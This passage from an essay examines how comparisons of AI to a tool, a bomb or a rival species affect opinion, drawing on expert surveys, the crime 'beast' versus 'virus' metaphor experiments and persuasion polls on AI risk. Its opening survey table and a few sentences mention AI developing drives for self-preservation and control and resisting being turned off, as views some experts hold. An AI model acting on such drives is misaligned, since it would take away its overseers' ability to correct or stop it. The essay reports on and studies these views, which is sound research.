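| Future AI systems will be tools without their own goals | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| We can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

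These clusters are beliefs that tend to go together, and many experts don't fit neatly into either. Overall, 37 per cent agreed that future AI systems would be tools and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 14 per cent must have held both views. The averages for safety researchers come from about ten people at most.

Many of the experts didn't know instrumental convergence, the main argument for the species comparison. Only 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. Of those who knew it, 29 per cent expected AI systems to remain tools, compared with 41 per cent of the rest, but the group was so small that this gap amounts to two or three experts. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.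 Of the experts who knew that idea, 15 per cent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. That may be true, but people who are already worried have more reason to read that research. The most worried experts also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could just as easily blame their worry on that lack of knowledge.

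The survey included one experiment on persuasion. Field randomly gave each expert either one of three warnings, including one by Russell, or a news article that didn't mention catastrophe. Concern rose slightly, but no more than chance could explain. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 20 for each text, so the experiment would have missed anything but a very large effect.

Field's statements also gave experts few ways to express other worries about AI. One respondent complained that people overlook "slow structural harms", and another was more afraid of "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Both fears fit the technology comparison and don't require AI to have goals.

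### Crime as a beast or a virus

Researchers can test whether a metaphor changes minds by randomly assigning people to read different ones. In the best-known experiment of this kind, described in *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. The statistics were the same in both versions.

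The students who read about a beast were more likely to suggest enforcement, such as more police and prisons, while those who read about a virus were more likely to suggest reforms, such as better schools. Only 3 per cent said the metaphor had influenced them, and most pointed to the statistics instead. Changing a single word had a similar effect in a second experiment. But thinking of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor made no difference.

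In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) ran four similar experiments and found that the metaphors had no effect. They added a group who read that crime was a "problem", without a metaphor. In the two experiments that measured opinions before and after, reading about rising crime made people favour enforcement whichever word the report used.

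In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that public opinion had shifted. People had seen neighbourhood watch, one of the policies on offer, as enforcement in 2011 but saw it as closer to social reform by 2014. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified it, an effect of metaphor appeared in Steen and colleagues' data too. Reclassifying an answer after seeing the results is a good reason for suspicion, even though a separate group of people had rated the policies. A new experiment that offered only police patrols or better education is more convincing, and it found a smaller effect than the original.

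| Experiment | Participants | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, several metaphorical phrases | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, one word | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| Steen and colleagues, 2014, largest experiment | 1,026, about a third of whom read "problem" | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, two policies | 521 | 61% | 53% |

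In 2011 the researchers reported that a metaphor could matter more than the difference between Democrats and Republicans. In the 2015 experiment, the metaphor's effect was about a third of that difference.

*A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* did find the effect. It also cites research in which metaphors about current German politics influenced only people who knew little about the subject. If the same is true of AI, a comparison with the bomb might have more effect on a voter who has barely thought about AI than on an official who works on it.

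*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined experiments on political metaphors in general, with a total of 34,783 participants, and found that the metaphors had some influence on opinions on average. The influence was greater when a metaphor shaped the whole message, as when a news story treats an election as a contest and reports mainly who is ahead. Thompson's comparison with nuclear weapons is closer to this than to a single word in a crime report, because his whole argument depends on it.

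Even so, the right comparison is unlikely to win an argument. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices persuaders make, such as whether to tell a story or how frightening to be. The better choice typically had an advantage roughly equivalent to persuading 55 people in a hundred instead of 45, and what worked better on average often worked worse in a particular case.

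### Which arguments about AI persuade people?

A few experiments have varied how people hear about AI. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a nationally representative survey experiment, Americans who read about AI as social progress supported it more than those who read about it as a Pandora's box. Pictures, including menacing robots from films, made no difference by themselves. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which a favourable account of AI's effect on the environment reduced support for regulating AI. Because that account made claims about what AI does, the experiment tested much more than a metaphor.

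No published experiment seems to have compared AI to the atomic bomb for some people, the combustion engine for others and a rival species for the rest, and then asked which policies they wanted. A good experiment would also need a group who read a plain description with no comparison. Without that group, as in the crime studies, nobody could tell how much of any change came from just reading about danger.

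The closest evidence on whether the comparisons change minds is an informal poll, which its organisers call "small and scrappy". In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, about 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. The first estimates averaged 24 per cent, though half were 11 per cent or less.

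The arguments that raised the estimates most were about human activity getting out of control, including one about AI as a source of catastrophic tools. Arguments about dangerous new agents, including the second species argument, raised them slightly less. This suggests that the technology comparison is slightly more persuasive, but the differences are too small to rely on, especially as only about 45 of the 500 people read each of the eleven arguments. In the main round, 65 per cent of people didn't change their estimate, and the average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

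One of the eleven arguments, included as a dummy, was only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling, although it was among the least effective at raising their estimates. In an earlier round that listed counterarguments under each argument, three times as many people lowered their estimate as raised it. People evidently didn't have firm views on the question, and a poll like this can't show whether any change would last.

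Persuading people that a risk exists is also different from getting them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. This result is about the harm a message describes rather than the comparison it uses, since a campaigner could warn about jobs by comparing workers to horses or AI to a cleverer species.

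### Do people choose the comparison that suits them?

If comparisons persuade even slightly, people have a reason to pick the one that serves their interests. A company that wants to avoid strict rules might call AI a tool. An army trying to justify a larger budget or more control over suppliers might call it a weapon, and a campaign group seeking attention and donations might call it a rival species.

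This explanation is too loose, since it fits almost any choice. A company could also gain from comparing AI to the bomb, because this makes its product sound powerful and might lead to licences that small competitors can't afford. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Meet the Bulletin's new editor-in-chief, Sharon Weinberger* (2024) mentions that Altman suggested a regulator like the one for American nuclear plants. But it also lists leading AI scientists and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, among those who have used the nuclear comparison, and they don't share OpenAI's commercial interests. Amodei's version of the comparison suited a company with Chinese competitors, but Thompson then used it against that company.

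Field's survey gives the explanation some support, because each group's view suits its work. People in industry were the most inclined to see AI as a tool, and safety researchers were the least. But people in industry also disagreed most strongly that safety work wastes time, which is odd if they were simply defending their employers. People also choose jobs partly because of what they already believe, so someone who left the industry out of fear would appear in a survey only as a worried outsider.

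Campaigners who warn of extinction use the theme that did worst in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. If they cared only about winning public support, they would presumably talk about jobs and children instead. The simplest explanation is that most of them believe what they say, though they might be trying to persuade officials or wealthy donors rather than the public, or might not know what works.

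Researchers could test this better by following the same people as they move between universities, companies and governments, to see whether their comparisons change after their interests do. They could also check whether a company describes AI one way to investors and another to regulators. Interests plausibly influence which comparison people choose, but without such studies nobody knows how strongly.
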